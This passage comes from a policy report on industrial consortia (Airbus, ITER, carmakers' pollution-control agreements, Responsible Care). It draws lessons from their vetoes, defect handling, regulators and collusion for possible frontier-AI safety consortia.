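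They reached a compromise in time for a commercial launch on 23 June. Toulouse would assemble the A380 and Hamburg would fit out the cabins. Aircraft for long-distance routes would then fly back to Toulouse for delivery, while the rest would leave from Hamburg. The official reason for this split was that Hamburg's runway was too short for a fully loaded A380. But Moxon and Kingsley-Jones's *With the A3XX commercially launched* cites industry sources who admitted that every aircraft could have left from Toulouse. The board gave the final go-ahead on 19 December 2000, when Airbus had 50 firm orders (BAE Systems, *Full Industrial launch of Airbus A380 programme*, 2000).

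The cancelled meeting delayed the launch by about four weeks, in a process that took more than four and a half years from the creation of the first planning division to the final go-ahead. Market studies, design work and the search for customers took far more of that time. The compromise probably cost more than the delay, since Airbus would have to move every A380 it built between the two cities.

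A member of an AI consortium could use a veto in the same way, by refusing to approve a shared safety test until the others agreed to put a data centre in that member's country. An outsider who looked only at how fast the consortium made decisions would miss most of the cost of this bargaining.

### What the 2001 merger changed

The partners announced the merger on the day of the A380's commercial launch. The French, German and Spanish partners were combining to form the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS), which would own 80 percent of Airbus, and BAE would own the other 20 percent. Airbus began to operate as one company in January 2001, and the owners completed the legal steps that July, according to BAE Systems (2001).

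The owners handed their Airbus design offices and factories to a single management team. EADS's *Reference Document Financial Year 2000* (2001) explains that launching a new aircraft or approving an annual budget no longer required unanimity. BAE kept a veto over the three-year business plan, over acquisitions and sales worth more than $500 million, and over some changes that would reduce its stake. BAE could also make EADS buy its shares if it disagreed with certain strategic decisions.

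The merger left the division of work largely unchanged. Doyle, writing in Flight International during the merger talks, cited reports that BAE had secured a binding contract to keep designing and building the wings. The owners expected the merger to save at least €350 million a year by 2004, a little over 2 percent of the €15.7 billion turnover given in Lagardère's *EADS and BAE SYSTEMS announce formation of the new Airbus company* (2001).

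National vetoes also remained at EADS, Airbus's parent company. The founders voted their EADS shares through a holding company with nine directors: four from the German side, four from the French side and one from the Spanish state. A decision needed six votes, so the four German directors or the four French directors could block it by voting together. The French state could separately block large acquisitions and strategic alliances. EADS also had two chairmen and two chief executives, with one French and one German in each role.

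### The A380's wiring

The A380 was the merged company's first big project, and it had the kind of trouble that unified management is supposed to prevent. France still built the nose, Germany most of the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail. Noël Forgeard, then Airbus's chief executive, asked engineers in every country to use the same design software, Catia 5. Engineers in Germany balked and kept using the older Catia 4, according to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006). Tom Williams, who later took charge of production, told the newspaper that they had also entered their work into the shared digital model in ways that distorted the results.

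Each A380 contained 98,000 wires and 40,000 connectors. After production started in mid-2004, workers found that some wires were too short to connect the main fuselage to the nose, and others were too thick to bend as they did in the model. Airbus played down the trouble for two years. A French union leader accused the Germans of hiding it to protect their jobs. Given the rivalry between the sites, the accusation is weak evidence about the Germans' motives, but it shows how little the sites trusted each other.

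Airbus's own explanation was less pointed. In October 2006 it blamed the late introduction of the three-dimensional wiring model and its users' inexperience, according to domain-b's *Airbus confirms further A380 delay and launches company restructuring plan* (2006). Christian Streiff, then chief executive, said that the wiring software was incompatible with the aircraft's main design software. In the Los Angeles Times' *Airbus Hit Hard by A380 Setback*, he said that installing the wires took nearly six months per aircraft instead of two.

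Airbus had planned for the A380 to enter service in early 2006, but the first one began flying passengers for Singapore Airlines on 25 October 2007 (EADS, 2007). Airbus had originally planned to deliver 25 A380s that year but now expected to deliver only that one. *Airbus superjumbo disaster to cost £3bn and thousands of jobs* (Harrison, 2006) put the total cost at €4.8 billion, nearly 14 times the annual savings the owners had expected from the merger.

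Repairs were slow. In early 2007, another 20 aircraft still had to fly from Toulouse to Hamburg, where workers replaced the wiring by hand. Schwartz (2007), in *Big plane, big problems*, reported that software allowing the two sites to work together would not be ready until the end of 2008. Airbus changed the delivery schedule again in May 2008, according to EADS's *A380 production ramp-up revisited* (2008).

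This could mean that merging does little to help coordination, or that Airbus had not really merged. Streiff leaned towards the second explanation, attributing the failure partly to incomplete integration, according to AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet*. His remedies were common tools at every site and engineering teams drawn from several countries. The merger had given the chief executive the authority to demand a common system, but Airbus had not made sure the sites used one.

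Streiff's explanation is plausible, but a fully unified company can have similar trouble. Boeing delivered its first 787 more than three years late, after handing much of the design and production to outside suppliers. Dividing a complicated design among separate organisations seems to cause problems regardless of who owns those organisations.

Merged AI labs would start with different training code, test software and ways of recording incidents. If one team tested a model with internet access and another tested it without, a shared chief executive could not combine their results into one estimate of risk. Airbus played down the wiring trouble for two years, which is the more worrying precedent because, even after a merger, staff who expect their site to lose work if they admit a fault have a reason to stay quiet.

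### Ending the vetoes

BAE sold its 20 percent of Airbus to EADS in 2006 for €2.75 billion, leaving Airbus with one owner (EADS, 2007). The vetoes at EADS lasted longer. In December 2012 its main shareholders agreed to replace the founders' pact. France and Germany would each hold up to 12 percent of the shares and Spain about 4 percent. At least eight of the 12 directors would be independent, and no shareholder or group of directors would have a veto (EADS, 2012). Shareholders approved the change in March 2013, according to Australian Aviation's *EADS approves corporate overhaul* (2013).

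Even then the governments kept special rights. EADS placed sensitive French and German military work in separate "national defence companies", and three outside directors of each company needed the consent of that country's government. The three states also agreed to all vote against changes to certain governance rules if any one of them asked.

It took 12 years after the merger, and more than 42 after the consortium's founding, to remove the general vetoes. If the founders of an AI consortium accept vetoes to get everyone to join, and plan to drop them later, the vetoes will probably still be in place during the years that matter most.

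### Who decided how safe the aircraft had to be

In the disputes described above, the partners argued over assembly lines, wing work and money. They did not need to bargain over a minimum level of safety because they, like Boeing, could not sell an airliner until aviation authorities had certified it. Airbus and Boeing also faced many of the same inspectors, since each needed approval in both Europe and the United States. In 1993 the Airbus A330 became the first aircraft to receive European and American certification at the same time.

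These requirements shaped the A380 long before it flew. A stretched version might carry 1,000 people, so Airbus planned nine doors on each side and new escape slides to meet the evacuation rules. It also studied the turbulence behind the aircraft, hoping to convince the authorities that other planes could safely follow it as closely as they follow a Boeing 747.

Outside certification greatly reduces free-riding on safety. If one partner had skimped on its section and the aircraft had failed certification, that partner would have lost sales along with the others. Boeing also could not undercut Airbus by selling an uncertified aircraft. Frontier AI has no equivalent that binds every developer in every large market. A standards body run by AI companies could keep a model off the market only if governments gave it that power.

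Regulators certified the A380's design in 2006, while Airbus was still struggling to build the plane in quantity, so the production delay was not a safety investment.

### The 737 MAX

The certification system can still fail if a manufacturer withholds information, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Boeing, a single company with no partners to consult, launched the MAX in 2011 after Airbus had begun winning orders for a more fuel-efficient A320. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor, although the aircraft carried two.

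During development, Boeing made the software more powerful. It later admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the American regulators who decided what training airline pilots would need. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep that training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

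In its 2020 report on the crashes, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed production pressure, poor technical assumptions and concealment at Boeing. It also blamed weak oversight by the regulator, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The repaired software compares both sensors, a change that would have cost very little compared with the roughly $20 billion Boeing later estimated it had lost. Unified control let Boeing decide quickly, but it did not lead the company to take this precaution.

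Competition with Airbus was part of the pressure on Boeing, so the MAX also supports the argument that racing makes firms cut corners. If Boeing and Airbus had been partners, Boeing would have had less reason to hurry. A partner with a veto might also have objected to the single sensor, but only if it had known about it. An extra reviewer adds little protection if the firm under review controls what information it gets. The Airbus partners concealed their costs from one another for decades, and Boeing concealed the software's power from its own regulator.

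### The limits of one comparison

We cannot tell from Airbus and Boeing whether consortia invest more or less in safety than single firms. Neither has published figures that would let us compare their safety spending over these decades, and the Airbus partners could not even calculate their joint profit. Both companies also had to meet the same certification rules, which would hide much of any difference in what they would have chosen to spend. The MAX crashes don't allow a comparison between a consortium and a single firm either, because Airbus had been a single company for more than a decade when the MAX entered service in 2017.

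Fatal accidents are also too rare to settle the question, because one fault can dominate a manufacturer's record. In 2009 an Airbus A330, a type the consortium had developed, crashed into the Atlantic after its speed sensors iced over and the crew lost control, killing 228 people. Airlines had already reported similar icing on other flights, and the merged company had not yet replaced the sensors across the fleet. A comparison that began with this accident would make Airbus look careless both as a consortium and as a merged company.

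## ITER: seven members, unanimous decisions and an outside safety regulator

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed in 2006 to build it to find out whether fusion, the process that powers the Sun, could be a practical source of energy. Unlike Airbus, which had four partners and a product to sell, ITER has seven members and nothing to sell. States that built frontier AI together under a treaty might organise the work much as ITER's members do. Safety at ITER can also be studied separately, because a French regulator outside the members' control has to approve the main steps of construction.

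### Who decides and who pays

Europe covers about 45 percent of the construction cost and each of the other six members about 9 percent. Members provide only a tenth of the resources in cash, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. They supply the rest as magnets, buildings and other parts. Fusion for Energy is Europe's "domestic agency", which orders Europe's parts from companies. Each of the other members has its own agency. A central organisation designs the reactor, writes the specifications and assembles the parts. Its director-general reports to a council of the members' representatives, which normally meets twice a year.

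Members prefer to contribute parts rather than money because they want their own industries to learn how to build fusion reactors. Science (2014) reported that six nations were making superconducting cable for the magnets, and that Korea and Europe were each building part of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber where fusion will take place. ITER's members accept this duplication so that they can learn, whereas Sematech's members pooled research partly to avoid it. States that joined an AI project to build up their own expertise might also insist on a share of every important task.

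The members' treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), requires unanimity for major decisions, including those on the total budget, changes to the cost shares, the choice of director-general, the main management structure, the staff rules and the admission of new members. On most other matters, including the annual budget and yearly schedule updates, the members must seek consensus but may vote if they don't reach it, with votes weighted by contribution. Decisions on safety and licensing also need the consent of Europe, the host.

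Leaving ITER is harder than leaving Sematech was, which required only two years' notice. A member other than Europe can withdraw once the treaty has been in force for ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction cost.

The treaty makes the director-general responsible for safety and for the quality of the parts, but the domestic agencies hold most of the money and the contracts for those parts.

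### A change to the building

Europe had to construct the reactor's main building, but only the central team could specify what would go inside, and that team was not ready when work was due to start. Fusion for Energy agreed to begin with data for the first floor and receive data for the other seven in stages. The central team missed the agreed dates and kept changing the design.

Suppose the team decided that a cooling pipe had to pass through a wall on the third floor. It would send a new specification to Fusion for Energy, whose designers would redraw the wall and recheck its steel reinforcement. Fusion for Energy would then negotiate a price with the builder, who might already have ordered the steel. If Fusion for Energy objected to the change, Europe's representatives could take the dispute to the council. The builder might have to wait through all of this.

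If the change cost €10 million, Europe would have paid nearly all of it, because until 2015 agencies had no adequate way to make the central organisation compensate them for such changes. If the members had split the bill by construction share, Europe would have paid about €4.5 million and the others about €0.9 million each. The central organisation could therefore order changes without paying for them, and the agency that paid had good reason to resist.

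Fusion for Energy reported delays of up to about 45 months in its own work, mainly on the buildings, and blamed late data and constant changes. It had an interest in blaming ITER's central organisation, but other accounts also describe serious trouble. According to *Science*, work on the reactor's foundations stopped for eight months from June 2013 after disputes over the design. Osamu Motojima, then director-general, acknowledged in *Status Report of the ITER Project* (2013) that the building complex was 23 months late and that the project had recently reached only about 52 percent of its planned milestones.

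### The 2013 assessment and the reforms that followed

Every two years, the council must appoint an independent assessor to examine ITER's management. In 2013 William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the review with two other Americans. His team found that the council acted only on unanimous decisions and that this had, in Science's words, a "devastating effect" on cost and schedule. It also found that political considerations often swayed the council's votes. Domestic agencies that disagreed with the central managers sometimes bypassed them by lobbying through their council delegates.

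The treaty did not require unanimity for most routine business, so the members had extended their vetoes by habit. This may have been hard to avoid, because a member that lost a vote would still be making parts the others needed and could deliver them late. Members of an AI consortium might likewise be unwilling to outvote a partner whose chips or staff they depended on, even if the charter allowed majority voting.

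The assessors made 11 recommendations. According to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014), they called for new leadership with experience of large projects, fewer senior managers, less bureaucracy, stronger engineering of the machine as a whole, a realistic schedule and a "nuclear safety culture". Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) adds that they wanted the central staff to treat the agencies' success as their own. An Indian team had raised many of the same management problems in 2011. This time, in February 2014, the council approved reforms in response to every recommendation. A US senator still doubted that ITER could carry them out, and in April she threatened to cut off US funding.

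The new director-general, Bernard Bigot, took over in March 2015, 13 months after the council's decision. He and the heads of the domestic agencies formed an executive project board that could settle disputes without waiting for the council. A reserve fund began to cover the agencies' costs when the central team ordered changes. The central organisation and the agencies set up joint teams, starting with 64 people who worked on the buildings. In June 2015 Bigot banned further changes that would affect the buildings' design.

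Decisions about the buildings probably became faster. In the second half of 2015, Fusion for Energy finished the design of the first three levels of the main complex and approved the fourth. Its schedule index, which compares milestones reached with milestones planned, rose from an average of 63 percent in 2014 to 78 percent in 2015. Fusion Power Associates reported that ITER then met every milestone the council had set for 2016 and 2017. However, the council had chosen those milestones in late 2015 as part of a slower schedule, so they were easier to meet. None of these figures measures how long a decision took. The ban on design changes was one man's order, so some of the improvement came from giving the centre more authority, which the members might have done without a new board.

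The reforms also came too late to change some choices. In *Pull together for fusion*, Bigot wrote that it would be too costly to change how the members were making the vacuum vessel. He thought forming a joint assembly team earlier would have saved time and money.

### The defects and the regulator's refusal

Fusion cannot run out of control as a nuclear chain reaction can. But ITER will use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the fusion reactions will make parts of the machine radioactive. The vacuum vessel is the first barrier that keeps radioactive material in. The treaty puts ITER under French safety law, so France's nuclear regulator, ASN, set "hold points", stages of construction that ITER may not begin without ASN's approval. One of them covers the assembly of the vessel from nine steel sectors, each weighing about 440 tonnes.

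ITER asked for that approval in February 2021. The regulator refused in January 2022 in a letter titled *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (ASN, 2022). The first two sectors to reach the site had the wrong dimensions, so ASN could not be sure that ITER's planned methods for welding them and checking the welds would work.

Most of ASN's other objections concerned radiation and the building. ITER had not shown that it could limit workers' exposure, and it had not finished designing the radiation shielding, whose weight would rest on the same supports as the reactor. Its model of the building left out recent changes in weight and the fact that the foundation slab had come away from some of its earthquake bearings. In 2014, ASN had let ITER pour part of this slab on condition that it would later prove the load was not excessive. Starting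 to build before the design was final had already caused delays and extra costs for Europe, and now it was holding up the safety approval.

ASN urged ITER not to do anything to the defective sectors that would be hard to reverse. A month later, in *Tokamak assembly hold point*, ITER's head of safety and quality, Gilles Perrier (2022), called the errors "limited" and said ITER would adjust its robotic welding. He understood the hold point to forbid welding sectors together, which would be irreversible, but not lowering one into the assembly pit. ITER lowered the first sector in May 2022.

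In November 2022, ITER announced defects in two components: the vessel sectors and the thermal shields, which are panels that protect the very cold magnets from heat. The sectors had warped because their steel shrank during welding, leaving gaps and misalignments of up to two centimetres where they should have met. In the shields, chlorine left over from manufacturing had helped to crack the cooling pipes, and ITER had to replace about 23 kilometres of piping, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

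The ITER project first detected problems more than a year before January 2023 but made them public less than two months before then, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ITER leaders outline plan for component repairs and replacements* (2023). The treaty requires members to share inventions from ITER freely for public fusion research, but this requirement evidently did not ensure prompt public reporting of faults.

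### Did divided responsibility cause the defects?

Shrinking welds and chlorine residue are manufacturing faults that could also occur in a project run by one company. Korea had built the first sectors to arrive, so a mismatch between Korean and European factories did not cause these faults.

The division of responsibility probably affected ITER's handling of the faults more. The central organisation had to guarantee quality but could not simply dismiss a supplier whose contract was with a member's agency. Rejecting a sector would have meant refusing a member's contribution when the project was already late. In its report on 2022, ASN found "a lack of safety culture" in the handling of some manufacturing faults, including those in the vessel. Madia's team had recommended a stronger safety culture nine years earlier, so the reforms appear to have improved the schedule more than the handling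 of defects.

The council seems to have regarded the failure as shared. In November 2022 it urged the central organisation and the agencies to build a "project-wide quality culture", according to the ITER Organization's *31st ITER Council*. But a single company behind schedule may also accept a bad part, and Boeing's record with the 737 MAX shows that a single company is not always candid about problems. The consortium's structure may have made the defects harder to deal with, but the evidence does not show that it caused them.

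### Who forced the correction?

ITER's own staff found the dimensional errors, but ASN prevented them from becoming permanent. If ITER had welded the sectors together in 2022, they would have been far harder to remove.

ITER had planned to repair the sector in the pit, but decided to take it out because of the thermal shields, not because the regulator forced it to. Pietro Barabaschi, who had become director-general in October 2022, said that the module had to be taken apart anyway to replace the pipes, according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. ITER lifted the module out in 2023. Workers then added metal to the edges of the sectors and machined them back to the right shape.

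The council did not call for repairs until ten months after ASN's refusal. Any member could have used its veto over the total budget to demand repairs sooner, but there is no sign that any did. This suggests that vetoes inside a consortium are a poor substitute for an outside inspector. Members had parts to deliver and had already spent money on the project, while ASN had no stake in the schedule.

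The treaty also kept the licensing decision away from the members, who could not have overturned a refusal by ASN through either a vote or a single member's veto. A joint AI project could copy this arrangement, but only if its host country already had a competent regulator with the power to stop training. France had decades of experience regulating nuclear plants, whereas no country has comparable experience with frontier AI.

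Even an experienced regulator depends on what the project tells it. ASN noted in 2024 that ITER had become more open about safety risks. In 2025, ASN's successor, ASNR, still found weaknesses in how ITER handled manufacturing faults and tracked safety-related work.

ITER has proposed to prove its safety in stages, because it cannot get some of the necessary data until earlier experiments have run. ASN considered this reasonable for an experimental machine but warned that choices made at one stage might leave ITER unable to show that the next was safe. AI developers also learn about some dangers only by running their systems, and could end up with an expensive model that they can't show is safe to use.

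In April 2026, ASNR also agreed to exempt the vessel from rules for pressurised equipment. Magnetic forces matter much more to the vessel's design than the pressure of its cooling water, so the exemption did not simply lower standards. ASNR (2026) required outside inspectors to check manufacturing, repairs and installation, and nuclear safety rules still apply to the vessel.

ITER still needed permission to weld the sectors and planned to apply for it in 2026. Meanwhile, it kept placing them in the pit, and by late November 2026 it had installed seven of the nine, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'* (2026). ASNR can still legally refuse permission, but each sector ITER installs makes a refusal more expensive. If the regulator found a serious fault now, removing the sectors would cost far more than it did in 2023.

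### Eighteen years of delay

ITER's starting date has moved from 2016 to 2034, but the meaning of "starting" has changed too.

| Date of the plan | Planned start | What would start |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | Completed reactor |
| Early 2014 | 2020 | First operation |
| 2016 | 2025 | A brief, low-energy test |
| 2024 | 2034 | A substantial research programme |

The pandemic and the defects announced in 2022 cannot explain the first nine years of delay, because ITER had already accepted the 2025 date in 2016. Poor governance, including the disputes over the buildings, accounts for some of those years. But part of the apparent delay came from replacing dates that were never achievable. According to Fusion for Energy, Madia's team concluded that none of the schedules the council had approved was based on a realistic view of what the organisations could do. The members had planned backwards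 from the date by which they wanted construction to end. First-of-a-kind engineering would have slowed any builder, and no one has built the same machine under simpler management for comparison.

The move in ITER's start date from 2025 to 2034 overstates the later delay. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Becoulet, described the 2016 plan as a rush to any symbolic experiment, with some key components still missing. Under the new plan, Baseline 2024, ITER will install more of the machine and test it more thoroughly before switching it on. Full fusion operation slipped by only four years, from 2035 to 2039, which is probably a better measure of the delay caused by the pandemic and the defects.

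Nuclear Engineering International reported that when ITER proposed Baseline 2024, it blamed its delays on the pandemic and the difficulty of making unprecedented components. Both explanations are credible, but they reflect less badly on ITER's managers than poor quality control would. The extra testing in the new plan is closer to safety investment than the earlier delays were, because ITER chose it to lower risk. But much of that risk is damage to an expensive machine rather than harm to the public.

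Costs are harder to compare because members mostly contribute parts rather than money, and each values its own contribution. By 2014 the estimated total had tripled to at least €16 billion, according to Science. American officials estimated that their country's 9.1 percent share would cost between $3.9 billion and $6.5 billion. GAO found that the United States could not set a firm budget for its part, partly because the international schedule was unreliable. In October 2025, the European Court of Auditors warned that Europe's contribution had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*).

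ITER has kept to Baseline 2024 so far. It installed the sixth vessel sector in July 2026, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). It received the last large component in October.

Money has become the more pressing problem. In June 2026 the council told ITER to plan for a shortfall of about €170 million a year, a fifth of its income. ITER prepared to cut 6 to 8 percent of its posts and defer work on about twenty systems, according to *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a protest letter from the staff union Renouveau & Démocratie. The council shortened the notice period for dismissals and ordered the cuts at the same two-day meeting, and ITER sent the final dismissal letters by the end of July. Changing the staff rules requires a unanimous vote, so a consortium whose seven members each hold a veto can still act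 quickly when none objects. The cuts came in the year ITER had planned to submit its safety case for welding the vessel.

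## Carmakers, chemical makers and nuclear operators: rivals cooperating on safety itself

Sematech, Airbus and ITER existed to build or improve something, and safety was one requirement among many. Carmakers, chemical companies and nuclear operators have cooperated directly on reducing harm, which is closer to what AI labs would do in a safety consortium. Authorities in the United States and Europe accused carmakers of using joint work on pollution controls to hold those controls back. Chemical companies that joined a common programme cut their pollution no faster than companies outside it. Nuclear operators set up their own inspectorate, which has probably made their plants safer.

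### American carmakers and smog

By the early 1950s researchers had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. On 1 July 1955 the American carmakers signed an agreement that let each use the others' patents on pollution controls, and they began exchanging technical data through their trade association. The arrangement looked like a sensible research joint venture, because each company could use what the others learned.

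But the carmakers also agreed not to publish their results, or offer a finished device to the public, unless all of them approved, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), a ruling by a federal court in California. A company with a working device therefore needed the consent of every rival, including those that might not be ready to match it.

On 10 January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring to end competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying outsiders' patents on those controls. Time's *Autos* reported that the alleged delays went back as far as 1953.

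One of them concerned a device that feeds unburned fuel from the crankcase, the housing beneath the cylinders, back into the engine. It cost buyers $5 to $10. Carmakers fitted it nationwide from the 1963 model year, but the government said they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. Fifteen states made the same charge in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), adding that some carmakers had been willing to go ahead in 1962. The states also alleged that the companies had agreed to delay an improved version that California was about to require.

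American factories built 8.6 million passenger cars in 1966. At that rate, a year's delay would have saved buyers at most $86 million and left millions of cars without the device, many of them for a decade or more.

The government's other main example was exhaust control. California required an approved system on new cars from the 1966 model year. Time reported before the suit that four outside manufacturers had spent some $20 million developing such systems. According to the Justice Department, the carmakers claimed they could not possibly have the equipment ready for 1966 models, and managed it only because the outside manufacturers had done so. The carmakers then fitted their own systems.

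The outsiders may have ended the delay, but they had little reason to try again. The states alleged that the carmakers appraised outside patents jointly and insisted that a licence offered to one be available to all on equally good terms. Under those terms, an inventor could not get carmakers to bid against each other for a head start.

The companies denied the charges, which Chrysler said would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government itself had encouraged. No court ever decided whether the charges were true. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without bringing an indictment, and the two sides then settled after eight months of talks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969). The carmakers refused any settlement that included an admission of liability.

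Later lawsuits didn't resolve the matter either. In 1973 the states and cities suing the carmakers conceded they were not trying to prove any specific delay in development. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay installing devices, but dismissed the claims because competition law exists to protect competition, not clean air. He still called the joint effort "less than spectacular" and said some companies had often used the agreement for selfish ends. Some of the slowness may have come from honest disagreement, since Chrysler wanted to modify engines while others favoured add-on devices.

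The settlement took effect as a court order on 29 October 1969. It barred the companies from sharing confidential information on pollution controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). A more precise revised order, the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), barred agreements to delay a device or to restrict a company's choice of when to install one, but allowed lawful joint research. It also required the carmakers to license their pre-1969 patents from the agreement to anyone, royalty-free.

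By 1973 the plaintiffs said the carmakers were "competing like crazy" on pollution control. The order may have helped, but Congress had also passed a law in 1970 requiring carmakers to cut the main pollutants by about 90 percent, so it is hard to tell how much of the new effort came from competition and how much from the law.

### German carmakers and the size of a tank

The European case involved a smaller decision and much better evidence. Many diesel cars inject a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to turn nitrogen oxides, a cause of lung disease, into nitrogen and water. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more fluid, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between June 2009 and October 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche met often to discuss this technology, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW,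 Volkswagen* (2021).

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that the carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks, how far a car should travel between refills, and a common estimate of how much fluid it would use. Each company then knew that its rivals would not try to win customers with cars much cleaner than the law required. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021) reproduces a statement in which Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge, said that all five had the technology to go beyond the legal standard.

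The Commission fined the Volkswagen group, which owns Audi and Porsche, €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement. All the companies admitted taking part. According to *Car emissions case*, a note by the law firm Kramer Levin, the Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, and it reduced the fines by 20 percent.

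These admissions make the case stronger than the American one, but the companies admitted to restricting competition, and the Commission did not need to show how much extra pollution resulted. It also did not find that the companies had jointly planned the software Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests, a separate scandal that broke in 2015.

The Commission objected to only some of what the engineers had done together. It told the companies they could standardise the opening through which drivers refill the tank, set quality standards for the fluid and develop software for dosing it. Like the American order, the Commission's position allowed rivals to share methods but not to agree on how much each would do with them.

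Both arrangements lasted for years before anyone outside stopped them. In the German case a member had a large financial reason to confess. If AI labs quietly agreed on weak safeguards, outsiders would probably find it even harder to notice, because a model's safety is harder to measure than a tank.

### Why partners may choose less

Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, use a model to show how an agreement to cooperate on cleaner products can make them dirtier. Two firms sell similar products. Each first chooses a level of cleanliness, v, at a cost of rv²/2, and then chooses how much to produce. Buyers will pay a dollar more for each unit of cleanliness, so firm 1 can charge

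p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs, and a is the most anyone would pay for a product with no extra cleanliness. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily one product can replace the other. If m is a minus the cost of making one unit, and the firms compete for sales, firm 1 will produce

q₁ = [2(m + v₁) − γ(m + v₂)] / (4 − γ²)

When γ is 0.5, one more unit of cleanliness raises a firm's own output by 0.53 and lowers its rival's by 0.13. A firm deciding alone ignores its rival's loss. Partners who want the highest joint profit subtract it, so they count a gain of only 0.40 and stop investing sooner. The two results are

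v (apart) = 4m / [r(2 − γ)(2 + γ)² − 4]

v (agreed) = 2m / [r(2 + γ)² − 2]

When m is 10, r is 2 and γ is 0.5, an agreement on cleanliness reduces cleanliness from 2.7 to 1.9 and raises each firm's profit from 18.5 to 19.0. The table also includes the cases where firms agree only on how much to sell, or on both sales and cleanliness.

| What the firms agree on | Cleanliness | Output per firm |
|---|---|---|
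| Nothing | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Cleanliness only | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Output only | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Both | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Firms that agree only on how much to produce make the cleanest products, because competition no longer erodes what they gain from being cleaner. But customers usually lose, since they can buy less and pay more. They benefit only if the products are close substitutes and making them cleaner costs little. A later paper, *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, extends the model to investments that also change production costs, and finds that output agreements that help customers are unprofitable for the firms.

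Competition authorities sometimes let firms coordinate on cleanliness but almost never on output, which is the reverse of what would maximise cleanliness in this model. If an agreement on cleanliness must leave customers no worse off, the partners have to return to a cleanliness level of 2.7, which they would have chosen without an agreement.

The result changes when one firm's effort also helps its rival, for example because buyers hear that an industry has cleaned up but don't know which companies did the work. Suppose a fraction s of each firm's cleanliness also raises demand for its rival's product. Partners then invest more than separate firms if s is greater than γ/2. When γ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.25, and if s is 0.6, an agreement raises cleanliness from 2.6 to 4.3. For identical products (γ = 1), the threshold is 0.5, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model of research spillovers.

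AI labs working together might do less to make their models reliable than they would separately, because reliability helps each lab win customers from the others. But they might do more to prevent a disaster, because one would discredit them all.

The model assumes two identical firms that keep their agreement and face no outside competitor. They make their products cleaner only because customers will pay for it. This assumption fits diesel exhaust poorly, because the exhaust mostly harms people other than the driver. If buyers would pay nothing for cleaner exhaust, the firms in the model would not make it cleaner, with or without an agreement, and would have no reason to collude.

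The German carmakers probably worried about regulators as well as customers. If one company shows that cleaner exhaust is practical, the government has a reason to demand it from everyone. Something similar seems to have happened in California, where carmakers fitted exhaust controls after outsiders had produced working ones. AI labs that chose their safeguards together could likewise avoid showing governments how much more they could do.

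Agreements that set a minimum are less dangerous than agreements on a common level or date, which hold the best companies to the pace of the slowest. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because buyers would save on electricity and water. A minimum like this makes the worst companies improve and leaves the others free to exceed it. But it does little unless someone checks that companies meet it.

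### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began with a shared loss of reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's trade association launched the programme in 1989 and required its members to take part.

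Such programmes often begin this way. In a study of trade associations' environmental codes, Jennifer Nash observes that the codes have appeared only in industries that the public sees as dangerous, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. A company can get much of the benefit of a trade association's lobbying without joining, so a demanding code risks driving members away.

Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 recommended practices, covering areas such as accident prevention, waste and emergency planning. It required companies to have certain procedures and staff but set no targets for cutting pollution. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a chemical process or, in principle, by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member but had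 not done so by the time King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

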